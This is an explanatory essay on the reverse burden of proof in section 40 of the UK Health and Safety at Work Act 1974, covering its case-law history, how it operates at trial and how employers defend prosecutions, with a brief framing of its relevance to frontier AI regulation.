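# The reverse burden of proof in section 40 of the UK Health and Safety at Work Act, and what it offers frontier AI regulation

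## What does section 40 say, and what does it mean to carry a burden of proof?

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 is the main statute on workplace safety in Great Britain. It places broad duties on employers, and on others whose work can endanger people, and makes it a crime to breach them. An employer must do what is "reasonably practicable", which is judged by weighing the danger against the money, time and trouble of removing it, so perfect safety is not required. If an employer is prosecuted, section 40 requires it to prove that it met this standard. Lawyers call this a reverse burden of proof, because the prosecution ordinarily has to prove guilt in English criminal law.

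### The duties, the offence and section 40

Sections 2 to 7 of the Act are known as the general duties. Under section 2, an employer must "ensure, so far as is reasonably practicable, the health, safety and welfare" of its workers. Under section 3, it must also run its business so that, again so far as is reasonably practicable, it does not expose other people, such as customers, contractors and passers-by, to risks to their health or safety. Because this duty concerns exposure to risk, an employer can breach it before anyone is injured. Section 2 lists some of the matters it covers, such as machinery, the handling of substances, training and supervision, but the Act does not specify which guard, valve or training course a particular workplace needs.

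Section 33 of the Act makes it a criminal offence "to fail to discharge a duty" under sections 2 to 7. Unlike some other offences in the same section, such as obstructing an inspector, this offence does not require intention.

Section 40 of the Act applies when someone is charged with breaching a duty to do what is "practicable" or "reasonably practicable", or to use "the best practicable means". For the first two duties, "it shall be for the accused to prove" that doing "more than was in fact done" was not practicable, or not reasonably practicable. For the third, the accused must prove that there was no better practicable means to use.

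*R v AH Ltd & Anor* (2021), a Court of Appeal case, shows how the provisions fit together. A nursing-home resident died in 2015 of burns from scalding bath water. Prosecutors charged the company that ran the home with exposing residents to the risk of scalding, and alleged that the right kind of thermostatic valve, regularly serviced, would have prevented the death. Section 3 imposed the duty, and section 33 made breaching it a crime, with a maximum penalty of two years' imprisonment, a fine or both. Under section 40, the company had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

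The reverse burden does not apply to every duty in the Act. Section 7 requires employees to take "reasonable care", and those words do not trigger section 40. The enforcement guide *Proving the offence*, from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the regulator that enforces the Act, draws this distinction. A machine operator and his employer can therefore stand trial over the same accident under different rules of proof, and the operator's rule is more favourable to the defendant. Later regulations, however, apply section 40, sometimes with modifications, to particular hazards, including major industrial accidents, offshore installations and work with genetically modified organisms.

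### What "reasonably practicable" means

The phrase "reasonably practicable" is older than the Act, and lawyers still take its meaning from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a coal-mining case that the Court of Appeal decided in 1949. According to a summary by CASCAIDr, an English legal-advice organisation, a hidden defect caused a fall from the side of a mine roadway, which killed a timberman. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required the mine owner to make the roof and sides of every such road secure. The owner could escape civil liability for a breach only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid or prevent it.

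In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, Lord Justice Asquith described the owner weighing "the quantum of risk" against the sacrifice a precaution would require, "whether in money, time or trouble". If there is "a gross disproportion between them", with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice, the owner has done enough.

Because the disproportion must be "gross", an owner may have to take a precaution that costs more than the harm it is likely to prevent. An ordinary cost-benefit test would excuse any such precaution. Suppose a £15,000 roof support would prevent harm worth £10,000. The support fails the ordinary test, but few people would call the disproportion gross, so under *Edwards* the owner would probably have to install it. If the support cost £1 million, the owner could leave it out. Asquith gave no multiplier for gross disproportion, so a court has to judge each case on its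 evidence. Plain "practicable", without "reasonably", is stricter still. HSE reads it as requiring whatever is possible in the light of current knowledge, regardless of cost.

The House of Lords, then the highest court, later applied much the same balance to the 1974 Act in *Austin Rover Group Ltd v Her Majesty's Inspector of Factories*. The relevant factors were the foreseeable risk of injury and the cost of the preventive measures. The test therefore takes account of how likely an accident was, and the severity of the accident that happened does not decide the case on its own.

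The Coal Board lost *Edwards* because its officials had never considered whether to support this road, although artificial supports already held up more than half of the roads in the mine. The burden was on the Board to show that support was not worth its cost, rather than on the claimant to show that it was, and the Board had no evidence of this. The House of Lords also placed the burden on the employer in a factory case, *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons*. *Edwards* was a claim for compensation, but section 40 puts the same task on a defendant in a criminal trial, where the word "burden" needs more care.

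### Legal and evidential burdens

English law uses "burden" for two different tasks. The legal burden is the duty to persuade the court of a fact. The jury, or the magistrates in a lower court, decide at the end of the trial whether the party carrying it has succeeded, and that party loses if they remain undecided. The evidential burden is much lighter. A party meets it by pointing to enough evidence to make the fact a live issue, and the judge decides during the trial whether there is enough.

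Self-defence is the usual example of a defence for which the defendant carries only an evidential burden. A man on trial for assault must point to some evidence that he was defending himself, but he need not convince anyone that it is true. The prosecution must then disprove self-defence, and if it fails, he is acquitted. If he carried the legal burden, he would have to persuade the jury that he was defending himself. In a passage that HSE quotes from the drugs case *R v Lambert* (2001), Lord Steyn called the transfer of a legal burden "a far more drastic interference with the presumption of innocence".

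The standard of proof, which is separate from the burden, is how strongly a party must persuade the court. The prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. Judges today mostly tell juries that they must be "sure" of guilt, and McKeown (2022), in *The Crown Court Compendium and the criminal standard of proof*, explains that the official guidance for judges treats the two expressions as equivalent. Civil courts use a lower standard, the balance of probabilities, which a party meets by showing that a fact is more likely than not. There is no intermediate standard for grave allegations, as the barristers' chambers 4BC notes in its summary of a 2008 House of Lords decision.

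A criminal defendant who carries a legal burden has to meet only the civil standard, which is the balance of probabilities. The authority usually cited is *R v Carr-Briant*, a corruption case reported in 1943. The same standard applies even in murder cases. The Court of Appeal observed in *Lambert* that a defendant who pleads diminished responsibility, a mental condition that reduces murder to manslaughter, must prove it on the balance of probabilities.

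Section 40 uses the words "to prove" without specifying which kind of burden it imposes, as the barrister Green (2021) points out in *The Reverse Burden of Proof in Health and Safety Prosecutions*. According to the law firm CMS, in *Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 and the reverse burden of proof*, Crown Court judges gave conflicting rulings until the Court of Appeal held in *R v Davies* (2002) that the burden is a legal one. An employer must therefore persuade the jury that, more likely than not, it could not reasonably have done more.

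### The presumption of innocence

The objection to such a rule starts from the presumption of innocence, the principle that the state must prove a person guilty before punishing them. Its best-known statement in English law is Viscount Sankey's in *Woolmington v DPP* (1935), which described the prosecution's burden as a "golden thread" running through the criminal law (Crosby, 2022, *'Well, the burden never shifts, but it does'*). But the House of Lords accepted in *Mancini v DPP* (1941) that Parliament could place the burden elsewhere by statute (case digest, *Golden Thread of British Justice*).

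For most of the twentieth century that settled the matter, because an English court could not question a clear Act of Parliament. The Human Rights Act 1998 changed this by giving effect in British courts to the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 6(2) of the Convention entitles everyone charged with a crime to the presumption of innocence, and section 3 of the 1998 Act requires courts to interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible. When a court does this by giving a statute a narrower meaning than its words suggest, lawyers say that it reads the statute down.

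*Lambert* shows how reading down can lighten a reverse burden. Police found Lambert with a bag of drugs, and he said that he did not know what was in it. The Misuse of Drugs Act 1971 required him to prove that. The House of Lords held that courts could read "prove" in that Act as imposing only an evidential burden, according to the law report in the Law Gazette. The ruling did not help Lambert, because most of the judges thought that the 1998 Act did not apply retrospectively to his trial. For the same reason, Oxford University Press's *Chapter 1 Interactive key cases* classes the remarks on reading down as obiter, meaning that they do not bind later courts.

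If a court read section 40 down in the same way, an employer would need only to point to some evidence that it had done all it reasonably could. The prosecution would then have to make the jury sure that the employer had not. The nursing-home company in *AH Ltd* asked for this reading, and the Court of Appeal rejected it.

### Which verdicts the burden changes

A numerical example shows how much the choice matters. A jury is already sure of the rest of the prosecution's case, namely that the employer owed the duty and exposed somebody to a risk. (The House of Lords held in *R v Chargot* that the burden passes to the defendant at about this point, in a passage that Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) quotes.) The jury has only to decide whether the employer could reasonably have done more, and after hearing the evidence it thinks this 55% likely.

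Suppose the jury thinks there is a 55% chance that the employer failed to do all it reasonably could. If the prosecution carries the legal burden, the verdict is not guilty, because the jury has to be sure of the failure. The verdict is the same if the employer carries only an evidential burden and has pointed to enough evidence to raise the issue, since the prosecution still has to make the jury sure. If the employer carries the legal burden, the verdict is guilty, because the employer had to show that it had probably done all it reasonably could, and the jury puts the chance of that at only 45%.

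If the jury thinks it 45% likely that more was reasonably practicable, the employer is acquitted under every rule, because a 55% likelihood that nothing more was reasonably practicable is enough to discharge even a legal burden. If the jury puts the likelihood that more was reasonably practicable at 99%, it convicts under every rule, provided that it counts 99% as sure.

| Likelihood that more could reasonably have been done | Prosecution carries the legal burden | Defendant carries only an evidential burden | Defendant carries the legal burden |
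|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| 55% | Not guilty | Not guilty | Guilty |
| 99% | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty |

The middle columns match because an evidential burden changes only who has to raise the issue. An employer that offered no evidence, and could point to none in the prosecution's case, would lose under an evidential burden too.

More generally, let *p* be the likelihood that more could reasonably have been done, and *s* the likelihood at which a jury is sure. When the prosecution carries the legal burden, the jury convicts if *p* is at least *s*. Under section 40 it convicts if *p* is at least 50%, because the employer must prove it more likely than not that nothing more could reasonably have been done. The rule therefore changes the verdict when *p* is at least 50% but less than *s*. In *Davies* the Court of Appeal acknowledged that a defendant in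 this position "may be convicted while a reasonable doubt exists".

The width of the band depends on *s*, which nobody can specify exactly. Courts disapprove of putting percentages on the criminal standard, so this arithmetic is an illustration, and no judge would give it to a jury. McKeown describes a survey of the public by the legal scholar Michael Zander in which three quarters of respondents wanted a probability of at least 90% before they would call themselves sure, while 5% would have settled for less than 70%. The respondents were not real jurors and had heard no evidence. A more recent survey, reported in *Are you sure?* (McKeown, Keane and Stares, 2026), points to a serious risk that jurors take "sure" to mean absolutely certain. A jury that required absolute certainty would acquit at 99% if the prosecution carried the legal burden, so section 40 would change that verdict too.

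Section 40 interests people who write about AI regulation because it makes the defendant prove that it did enough, and the companies that train the most capable models know far more than any prosecutor about which precautions they could have taken.

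## Where did the rule come from?

The rule in section 40 comes from claims for compensation. Injured miners and factory workers, or their families, sued under statutes that required safety only so far as was "reasonably practicable", and the judges had to decide which side must prove what was practicable. By the time Parliament passed the 1974 Act, the House of Lords had ruled, by three votes to two, that the burden of proof was on the employer.

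### The earlier mining law

The Coal Mines Act 1911, the statute in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, left little doubt that the mine owner bore the burden of proof. CASCAIDr traces this to sections 49 and 102(8), which together imposed an absolute duty with a defence that the owner had to prove. Owners could use that defence. The online case list *Health and Safety* (2018) includes *Coltness Iron Co v Sharp* (1938), in which a mine had exposed dangerous machinery for a few minutes because a necessary repair could not be done any other way. Lord Atkin could not accept that it was reasonably practicable to avoid exposing it.

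Other mining rules put the qualification in the duty itself. *Marshall v Gotham Co Ltd* arose from a death in a gypsum mine, where a slickenside, a smooth natural fracture in the rock, caused part of the roof to fall. Regulations of 1938 required the owner to make the roof secure "so far as may be reasonably practicable", according to ICLR's report of the House of Lords decision, *Marshall Appellant; and Gotham Co. Ld. Respondents* (1954). The company had a system of tapping the roof but did not prop it. ICLR's *Marshall v. Gotham Co. Ld* (1952), which reports the earlier Court of Appeal hearing, lists whether props were necessary as one of the issues.

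Under wording of this kind, an owner could argue that the law required only a roof as secure as was reasonably practicable, so he had broken no duty unless somebody proved that he could reasonably have done more. He could not argue this under the 1911 Act, because the duty there was absolute and he had to prove the defence. Factory legislation also used the newer wording, and in 1967 the House of Lords had to decide, in a factory worker's claim, what it meant.

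### Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons

On 18 May 1964 Alexander Nimmo was unloading railway wagons filled with bales of pulp at the factory of Alexander Cowan & Sons. He had to stand on the bales to unload them. One tipped up, and he fell, fracturing his skull and three ribs. He sued under section 29(1) of the Factories Act 1961, under which every workplace "shall, so far as is reasonably practicable, be made and kept safe".

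Nimmo alleged that the bales were insecurely placed and that his workplace was therefore unsafe. He deliberately did not allege that his employer could reasonably have made it safe. The lawyers on both sides had drafted the written case so that a court would have to decide whether he needed to. The company replied that the seller of the pulp had presumably loaded the wagons, that the company therefore had no control over how the bales lay, and that it could not reasonably have made the workplace safe. It also asked the court to dismiss the claim without hearing evidence, arguing that Nimmo had left out something he had to prove.

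The Scottish courts agreed with the company. Lord Hunter, who heard the case first, ruled against Nimmo in December 1965, and the appeal judges of the Court of Session upheld his decision in June 1966. The House of Lords reversed it in *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd* (1967) and sent the case back to Scotland to continue, so the ruling settled who had to prove the point but not whether the company was liable.

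Lord Reid, who dissented, explained why this mattered in practice. If the company was right, a claimant would have to set out in advance a particular method of making the place safe and support it with evidence. If Nimmo was right, he could wait for the company's evidence and cross-examine its witnesses, and he would have to put forward a method of his own only if he meant to call evidence about it. If neither side could show whether a safer way of unloading the wagons was feasible, Nimmo would lose under the Scottish courts' rule, but the company would lose under the Lords'.

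Lord Guest, Lord Upjohn and Lord Pearson formed the majority. As Lord Griffiths later summarised their view in *Regina v Hunt (Richard)*, a House of Lords drugs case, once the claimant or prosecutor had proved that the workplace was unsafe, the defendant could be excused only by proving that making it safe was not reasonably practicable. All five judges accepted that, where the wording of a statute did not settle who bore the burden of proof, a court should consider the problem Parliament was trying to cure and how easily each side could prove the point, but they disagreed about the conclusion to draw from this.

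Lord Guest thought the object of section 29(1) was to provide a safe place to work. If an injured worker also had to prove what his employer could have done about the danger, many workers in unsafe places would have no remedy, and the section would do less to achieve that object. In most factories, the employer can also prove this more easily. A worker can describe the bale that tipped, but the employer knows how it buys and unloads its materials and what another method would cost. Nimmo's case was less clear-cut than most, because somebody else had loaded the wagons. Even so, the company was better able than he was to say whether it could have inspected the wagons first or asked the seller to pack them differently.

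### The case for the dissent

Lord Reid and Lord Wilberforce would have left the burden on the claimant. Lord Reid first asked what a prosecutor would have to prove under the same section. Nimmo's lawyers relied on a Scottish statute of 1954 under which the accused had to prove any "exception, exemption, proviso, excuse, or qualification". Lord Reid answered with a specimen charge from that statute, for use against a parent whose child had missed school, which included the words "without reasonable excuse". He concluded that the rule did not apply to this offence, even though the statute expressly mentioned excuses. A child's absence was a crime only if there was no reasonable excuse, so the lack of an excuse was part of the offence.

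The same reasoning fits section 29(1). An unsafe workplace does not breach the section if nobody could reasonably have made it safe. A prosecutor who proves only that the workplace was unsafe has therefore proved half of the offence, and making the defendant disprove the other half makes him prove his innocence. Lord Wilberforce accepted the orthodox principle that a person who relies on an exception must prove it. But the dissenters thought "so far as is reasonably practicable" set the limits of the duty, so a defendant who had done everything reasonably practicable had not breached it and did not need an exception.

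This is a strong argument about language, but it makes the burden of proof depend on where a drafter happened to put a phrase. Lord Reid himself described how confused the safety statutes were. Some imposed an absolute duty in one section and a defence in another, some wrote "so far as reasonably practicable" into the duty, and others required "all practicable steps". He often found it difficult to see any reason for the differences. If there was none, a mine owner and a factory owner might carry different burdens only because two drafters had different habits. The majority's approach avoids that result, although it requires a court to infer a burden that Parliament did not state.

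### Why a compensation claim governed prosecutions

An employer who breached section 29(1) committed a criminal offence and could also be sued for compensation. A worker who sued had to prove that breach, so Lord Reid reasoned that the worker must prove every fact that a prosecutor would, although only on the balance of probabilities. Lord Pearson, in the majority, took a similar view. The court in *The Port of London Authority v Tower Bridge Yacht & Boat Company Ltd* later cited both judges when it remarked that it would be odd for the burden to differ between criminal and civil cases.

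Lord Reid had used this link to protect employers, by reasoning from what a prosecutor must prove to what Nimmo must prove. Once the majority had rejected his reading of section 29(1), the same link meant that a prosecutor, like a claimant, did not have to prove that safety was reasonably practicable. The decision helped an injured man to recover damages, and it therefore also made employers easier to convict. Criminal lawyers still use it. *Blackstone's Criminal Practice 2025*, a practitioners' manual, gives the case its own heading under the burden of proof, according to ICLR's case page for *Nimmo v Alexander Cowan & Sons Ltd*.

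### From the Robens report to section 40

In May 1970 the government appointed a committee under Lord Robens to review the law on safety at work. Its report, *Safety and Health at Work* (1972), known as the Robens report, found many detailed rules spread across several main statutes and many regulations, with no general principle to connect them. The committee recommended a single Act that would begin with the basic duties of employers and workers, and the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work Act follow that plan. *Risk, Responsibility and Robens* (Sirrs, 2016) describes the reform as a move away from a "reactive, fragmented and piecemeal system".

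The committee had little faith in prosecution. Factory inspectors made some 300,000 visits in 1970, which led to prosecutions for fewer than 3,000 offences. The average fine for safety and health offences under the Factories Act was £40. The committee thought most breaches came from carelessness, ignorance or inefficiency, and it wanted criminal proceedings only for flagrant, wilful or reckless offences that had caused or could have caused serious injury. It proposed this as a policy on whom to prosecute. It did not suggest that the offence itself should require recklessness, and the 1974 Act does not require it.

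An appendix to the Robens report complained that judges were making safety law in compensation cases, where the parties cared more about who paid than about preventing the next accident. Parliament had added the clause that Nimmo relied on in 1959, because courts in such cases had held that a duty to provide safe access to a workplace did not require the workplace itself to be safe. In a passage about who had caused an accident, the appendix accepted that the burden of proof could decide whether a claimant won, but said such disputes generally had little effect on how the safety rules worked in practice. The committee suggested a general statement of principles to guide the courts, and wanted Parliament to correct known defects in the law promptly instead of leaving lawyers to argue about them for years.

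The Conservative government introduced a Bill in January 1974, but it lapsed when Parliament was dissolved the next month. The new Labour government then introduced a similar Bill with some significant additions, according to *An outline of the new law* in the trade magazine Commercial Motor. The resulting Act contained section 40, and within months an MP, Mr Skeet, asked ministers to amend it so that the prosecution would carry the burden of proof. Harold Walker, replying for the Department of Employment, refused, and said that Parliament had included the section "to put beyond doubt the burden of proof" (Hansard, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975).

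Walker's explanation suggests that ministers saw section 40 as confirming the existing position. The general duties use the same formula as section 29(1), "so far as is reasonably practicable", so a court that followed *Nimmo* would probably have reached the same result without section 40. Walker also justified the rule by saying that employers charged with these offences would already have considered what was practicable, because their duty required it. On this view, a prosecuted employer has to produce reasoning that it should have done before the accident. The Coal Board lost *Edwards* because it produced no such reasoning. But Walker's argument is weaker for an employer that did consider a danger carefully and still cannot persuade a jury, years later, that it reached the right answer.

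### The burdens that Parliament did not spell out

Two criminal cases show the kind of dispute that section 40 avoided. The Court of Appeal decided *R v Edwards*, which is unrelated to the coal case, in May 1974, the year the Act was passed. Police had raided the basement of Errington Edwards's premises in Brixton and found a bar and about 70 people, most of them drinking beer. A jury convicted him of selling alcohol without a licence, although the prosecution had called no evidence that he lacked one.

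Edwards's barrister argued that a defendant had to prove such a matter only when he alone was in a position to know it. Here the police could have checked a public register of licences. The court acknowledged that the argument had considerable merit if the rule depended on the defendant's special knowledge. But it had found no case since 1816 that explained how a court should decide who knew what, and it dismissed the appeal, holding that a defendant who said he had a licence had to prove it.

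The House of Lords returned to the subject in *Hunt*, decided in December 1986 and reported in 1987. Hunt was charged with possessing a drug. According to LCCSA's *R v Richard Hunt* (1986), a solicitors' association's note of the case, the issue was whether the prosecution must show that a statutory exception did not apply or the defence must show that it did. Lord Griffiths held that Parliament could place a burden on the defendant by implication. He found cases hardest when the possible defence appears in the clause that creates the offence. *Nimmo* had been such a case, and he drew on it for the factors that a court should consider.

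Lord Griffiths applied those factors more cautiously than the *Nimmo* majority. Ease of proof had helped an injured worker in 1967, but he used it to protect defendants, because a court should hesitate to conclude that Parliament meant to make anyone prove their innocence when this would be onerous. That caution does not help an employer charged under the 1974 Act. Section 40 expressly places the burden on the accused, so a court does not have to infer what Parliament meant, however hard the burden is to discharge. The section also applies one rule to all three of its "practicable" formulas, which removes much of the variation in drafting that had troubled Lord Reid.

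As Green points out, the wording still did not settle whether the burden was legal or evidential. The ordinary meaning of "prove" and Lord Griffiths's account in *Hunt* of what a statutory burden of proof requires both favoured a legal burden. The Human Rights Act 1998 later allowed employers to argue for the lighter, evidential burden. *Nimmo* could not settle that argument, because the judges in 1967 had considered only what Parliament intended, not whether a legal burden was compatible with a fair trial.

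## What does each side have to prove at a trial?

When an employer pleads not guilty, the prosecution must first make the jury sure that the employer exposed somebody to a risk. Only then does section 40 apply. How much section 40 matters therefore depends on how much the prosecution has to prove before the burden passes to the employer. The House of Lords settled that question in *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a death that nobody saw.

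### The prosecution's case

In January 2003 Shaun Riley was driving a dumper truck up a ramp when it overturned and buried him under its load, the trade magazine SHP reported in *Lords' ruling confirms burden of proof lies with employers* (2008). His employer, Chargot Ltd, was one of three defendants. The other two were Ruttle Contracting Ltd, the principal contractor on the site, and George Ruttle, a director of Chargot and managing director of Ruttle Contracting (Horlock and Snarr, *Proving it in reverse*, 2009).

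Investigators never established why the truck tipped over, but they found several safety failings at the site. According to CMS's *R v Chargot*, Riley was not wearing a seat belt, and there had been no training, safety helmets or risk assessment. A jury convicted both companies and Mr Ruttle, and all three had to pay substantial fines and costs. Mr Ruttle was fined £75,000 and had to pay £100,000 in costs.

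At the trial, the prosecution argued that it needed to prove only a risk of injury arising from the state of affairs on the site. The defendants said on appeal that the prosecution had to identify and prove particular things they had done or failed to do. If they were right, the prosecution would have had to choose a failing, such as the lack of training, and make the jury sure that it was a breach of duty, without knowing whether it had contributed to Riley's death.

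The House of Lords rejected the argument. Lord Hope, in passages that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *R v EGS Ltd* (2009), started from the wording of sections 2 and 3, which "describe a result which the employer must achieve or prevent" and do not lay down the means. The prosecution therefore has to prove only that the employer did not achieve the result. Lord Hope thought that an injury at work would usually be enough to prove this, because there would have been no accident if the employer had ensured the injured person's safety. So the prosecution did not have to prove that the missing training or risk assessment was a breach. The companies had to show that they had nevertheless done all they reasonably could.

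Lord Hope accepted that when nobody has been hurt, the prosecution must do more: it must identify the particular risk and prove how the employer fell short, not just assert that the workplace was dangerous. Under section 3, which protects people other than employees, it may also have to show how the defendant's business came to affect the person, even if that person was injured. The reverse burden is therefore easiest to trigger when an employee has been hurt in an accident.

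The defendant must also have fair notice of the claim against it, which LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008) gives as the overriding test. According to Casemine's online case summary, *Chargot Limited (t/a Contract Services) and others, R v*, the charges referred to risks "in relation to the driving or use of dumper trucks", and the Lords thought this was enough. The companies could tell from this wording which activity they had to defend, but not which precaution they should have taken.

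*EGS* shows how much this helps the prosecution. In April 2006 a nine-year-old boy was visiting his grandparents' flats, which had heavy electric steel gates. The exit button was on the inner face of a brick pillar, and a 160 mm gap separated the pillar from the closed gate. The boy leaned through the gap from outside and pressed the button. As the gates opened, the gap narrowed to about 110 mm and the gate crushed him against the pillar.

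EGS, a small company with one director, had installed the electrical components. The trial judge threw out the section 3 charge against it at the end of the prosecution's evidence, because he thought the prosecution had to prove that a reasonable company would have appreciated the danger and that EGS's work was connected to the accident. The Court of Appeal disagreed on both points and allowed the case to resume. It held that the prosecution had to prove a risk that was more than trivial or fanciful, but not that EGS should have foreseen it or had caused the death. A gap that let a child reach the button was enough to give EGS a case to answer.

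EGS had some evidence in its defence. A managing director from the largest group supplying such equipment accepted that installers commonly put the button there, HSE's specialist inspector agreed that no standard prohibited it, and EGS's director said he had expected a much narrower gap. After *Chargot*, this kind of evidence matters mainly at the section 40 stage of the trial, where EGS would have to do more than raise a doubt.

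In practice, prosecutors often prove more than they have to. HSE advises them to present evidence, before they close their case, of measures the defendant could reasonably have taken, because they may not get the chance later. This evidence, known as advance rebuttal, may come from an expert or from HSE or industry guidance. It also helps with sentencing, since the judge can consider how far the defendant fell short. Many contested trials probably look like an ordinary argument about whether a guard or a training course was worth its cost, and the reverse burden matters only if the jury cannot decide which side is right. But prosecutors can try to prove too much. In *EGS* the prosecution also alleged breaches of various regulations, standards and codes, and the Court of Appeal suspected that this had distracted the judge from a simple case.

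### When is a risk real?

The prosecution must still prove the risk itself to the criminal standard, and defendants have won on that point. James Porter was the owner and headteacher of a private school in Bangor, north Wales. According to Tes' *Head 'wrongly prosecuted for pupil death'* (2007), Kian Williams, a three-year-old pupil, jumped off the fourth step of a playground staircase. He injured his head, caught the infection MRSA in hospital and died. A jury convicted Porter under section 3, but the Court of Appeal allowed his appeal in May 2008.

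Lord Justice Moses said that no single test separates a real risk from a hypothetical one, and that the jury must look at the circumstances. The case summary *Regina v Porter* quotes the circumstances that helped the headmaster. Children had used the steps day after day with the same level of supervision, there was no record of an earlier accident, and nothing was wrong with the way the steps were built. The playgrounds also had walls, a fire escape and a raised bed that a child might jump from, and none of these had caused any trouble. Because the prosecution had not shown a real risk, Porter had nothing to prove under section 40 about what he could reasonably have done.

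A defendant therefore gains more by disputing the risk than by disputing the precautions. The jury must acquit if it cannot decide whether a danger was real, but must convict if it cannot decide whether a precaution was reasonably practicable. Defence lawyers thus have good reason to frame their evidence as being about risk wherever they can. In *Chargot*, Lord Hope approved *Porter* but called it exceptional, and the next attempt to widen it failed.

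That attempt was *R v Tangerine Confectionery and Veolia* (2011), in which the Court of Appeal heard two cases together. Tangerine had been fined £300,000 after an employee died while trying to unblock a sweet-making machine in Poole. Veolia, a waste company, had been fined £225,000 after an agency worker collecting litter at the roadside was killed in a collision involving a member of the public's vehicle. According to Solicitors Journal, Tangerine argued that the real risk was of a worker inexplicably entering the machine without isolating it as instructed, which it could not have foreseen. Veolia argued that the danger came from someone else's bad driving, which it could not control.

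The court dismissed both appeals but, following a recent Supreme Court decision, accepted that foreseeability is relevant to whether a risk exists at all. This softened what the same court had said in *EGS*. Only the danger has to be foreseeable, not how the accident happened. Anyone could foresee that the machine might crush a person. Whether Tangerine could have expected this man to climb in was a question about what it could reasonably have done, so it was for Tangerine to prove. Lord Justice Hughes added that the Act imposes "a duty on employers to think deliberately about things which are not obvious". Solicitors Journal doubted that the concession would change the result in the vast majority of cases.

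### What defendants bring to court

Once the burden has passed to the defendant, the jury hears a direction like the one in the trial that led to *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998). The Crown Court judge warned the jury that "all reasonable care is not enough" and that the law requires everything reasonably practicable. A company can be as careful as most people would expect and still be convicted if it could have taken one more measure at a proportionate cost.

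Much of the evidence defendants need is in records made before the accident. A risk assessment can show that the employer noticed the danger and weighed it against the cost of removing it. Training and supervision records can show that workers knew the safe method and that somebody checked whether they used it. Kingsley Napley's *Health and Safety / Corporate Manslaughter* (2026), a law firm's round-up of cases from 2025, shows how hard it is to defend a case without them. Cambridgeshire County Council did not assess the risks of its guided busway until five years after it opened, by which time somebody had died there. The council pleaded guilty and was fined £6 million.

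Records can also help the prosecution. The housebuilder Taylor Wimpey pleaded guilty after a temporary stairwell covering collapsed under a 17-year-old apprentice. HSE found that the joists should have had props beneath them, and the company's own safety manual said so repeatedly. An employer whose own manual calls for props can hardly argue that they were not reasonably practicable.

Industry standards and common practice help a defendant if they deal with the danger that arose. In *EGS*, the Court of Appeal was unimpressed by evidence that installers usually put the button on the inside of the pillar, because it saw no reason to think they did so where the gap was wide enough for a child to lean through.

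Approved codes of practice carry more legal weight than ordinary guidance. HSE explains that under section 17 of the Act, a court will treat proof that a defendant did not follow a relevant provision of a code as proof that it broke the law, unless the defendant shows that it complied in some other way. This second reverse burden is narrower than section 40 in one respect, because the employer can learn from the code in advance what the court will compare its conduct with. Section 17 does not make following the code proof of compliance, although a defendant that followed it will want the jury to know.

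Expert witnesses help the jury judge how likely an accident was and what could have prevented it. David Ball, a professor of risk management, gave evidence for Porter. In *EGS* the prosecution's expert proposed a specific alternative: putting the button at least 850 mm from the gate or pillar, perhaps on a post. A proposal like this gives the defence something definite to answer. EGS could have brought evidence about what a post would cost, whether it would have worked on that driveway, and how much danger it would have removed.

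A defendant that argues that an extra safety measure was too expensive needs evidence of what it would have cost and how little danger it would have removed, but the Coal Board in *Edwards* had no evidence of either.

### When a worker made the mistake

Many accidents happen because somebody at the scene was careless. A company acts only through people, so the courts had to decide whose carelessness prevents the company from proving that it did all it reasonably could.

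Large companies have argued that only their senior managers' conduct counts. British Steel had engaged two men to reposition a heavy section of steel platform at its Sheffield plant, with an engineer responsible for the work method and supervision. The work was not done safely, and the steel fell and killed one of them. British Steel argued that it was not liable unless its "directing mind", the people at the top, was involved. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in 1994, saying that accepting it would "drive a juggernaut through the legislative scheme". Large firms in dangerous industries would escape liability most easily, because their directors are furthest from the work. According to the case summary *Regina v British Steel Plc*, it is no defence that senior managers took all reasonable care to delegate the job to somebody competent.

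British Steel's barrister replied by asking whether a company commits a crime if an employee drops a spanner near a visitor. The court thought that nobody would prosecute such a case, and that a judge who had to deal with one would impose no punishment. That answer is unsatisfactory for employers because it leaves a blameless company relying on the prosecutor's good sense.

In *R v Gateway Foodmarkets* (1996), the court found a better answer in the words "so far as is reasonably practicable". A company is liable unless all reasonable precautions have been taken "by the company or on its behalf". On this approach, a company that has taken proper precautions against dropped spanners is not guilty just because someone drops one. This did not help Gateway, because the managers of one of its stores were at fault, and LCCSA's *R v Gateway Foodmarkets Ltd* (1996) notes that the failure need not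 be at head office. The court left open whether a company is liable when only a more junior employee is at fault.

Nelson Group Services, which installed and maintained gas appliances, provided the test case two years later. It employed between 800 and 900 fitters and ran its own training centre. The prosecution accepted that the fitters in the two relevant cases had proper training, certificates, instructions and equipment. In Swindon, a fitter disconnected a dangerous gas fire and left the pipe uncapped. In Petersfield, two fitters installed a cooker and did not properly test for leaks, and the householders smelled gas later that day. Juries convicted the company under section 3 in both cases.

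The Court of Appeal quashed the Swindon conviction. The judge had, in effect, told the jury that if the fitter left the pipe open, the company could not have done everything reasonably practicable. That made the defence worthless when an employer most needs it. The court held that an employer can still prove its defence when a worker has been careless, by showing that it did everything reasonably practicable to ensure that the worker had the right skill and instruction, a safe system of work, adequate supervision and safe equipment. The fitter can himself be prosecuted, so the court did not think that protecting the public required the company to be criminally liable for every isolated mistake.

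But the court upheld the Petersfield conviction, which had carried a £250 fine. The judge there had directed the jury properly, and the jury still did not accept that the company had done enough. Jurors do not give reasons, but the prosecution's concession covered training and equipment and did not mention supervision, so perhaps the company failed to prove that it checked its fitters' work closely enough. *Nelson* entitles a careful employer to put its case to the jury, but the jury may not believe it.

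*Nelson* also quoted an earlier decision about contractors. Associated Octel, which ran a chemical plant, had hired a specialist firm to repair the lining of a tank. One of the firm's workers was badly burned. The Court of Appeal said that a company often hires an expert contractor because it lacks the expertise itself, so relying on the contractor may be all it can reasonably do. But the court upheld Octel's conviction, as did the House of Lords. Lord Hoffmann said that a company must take reasonably practicable steps to avoid risks arising from inadequate arrangements with its contractors, as well as from the state of its premises.

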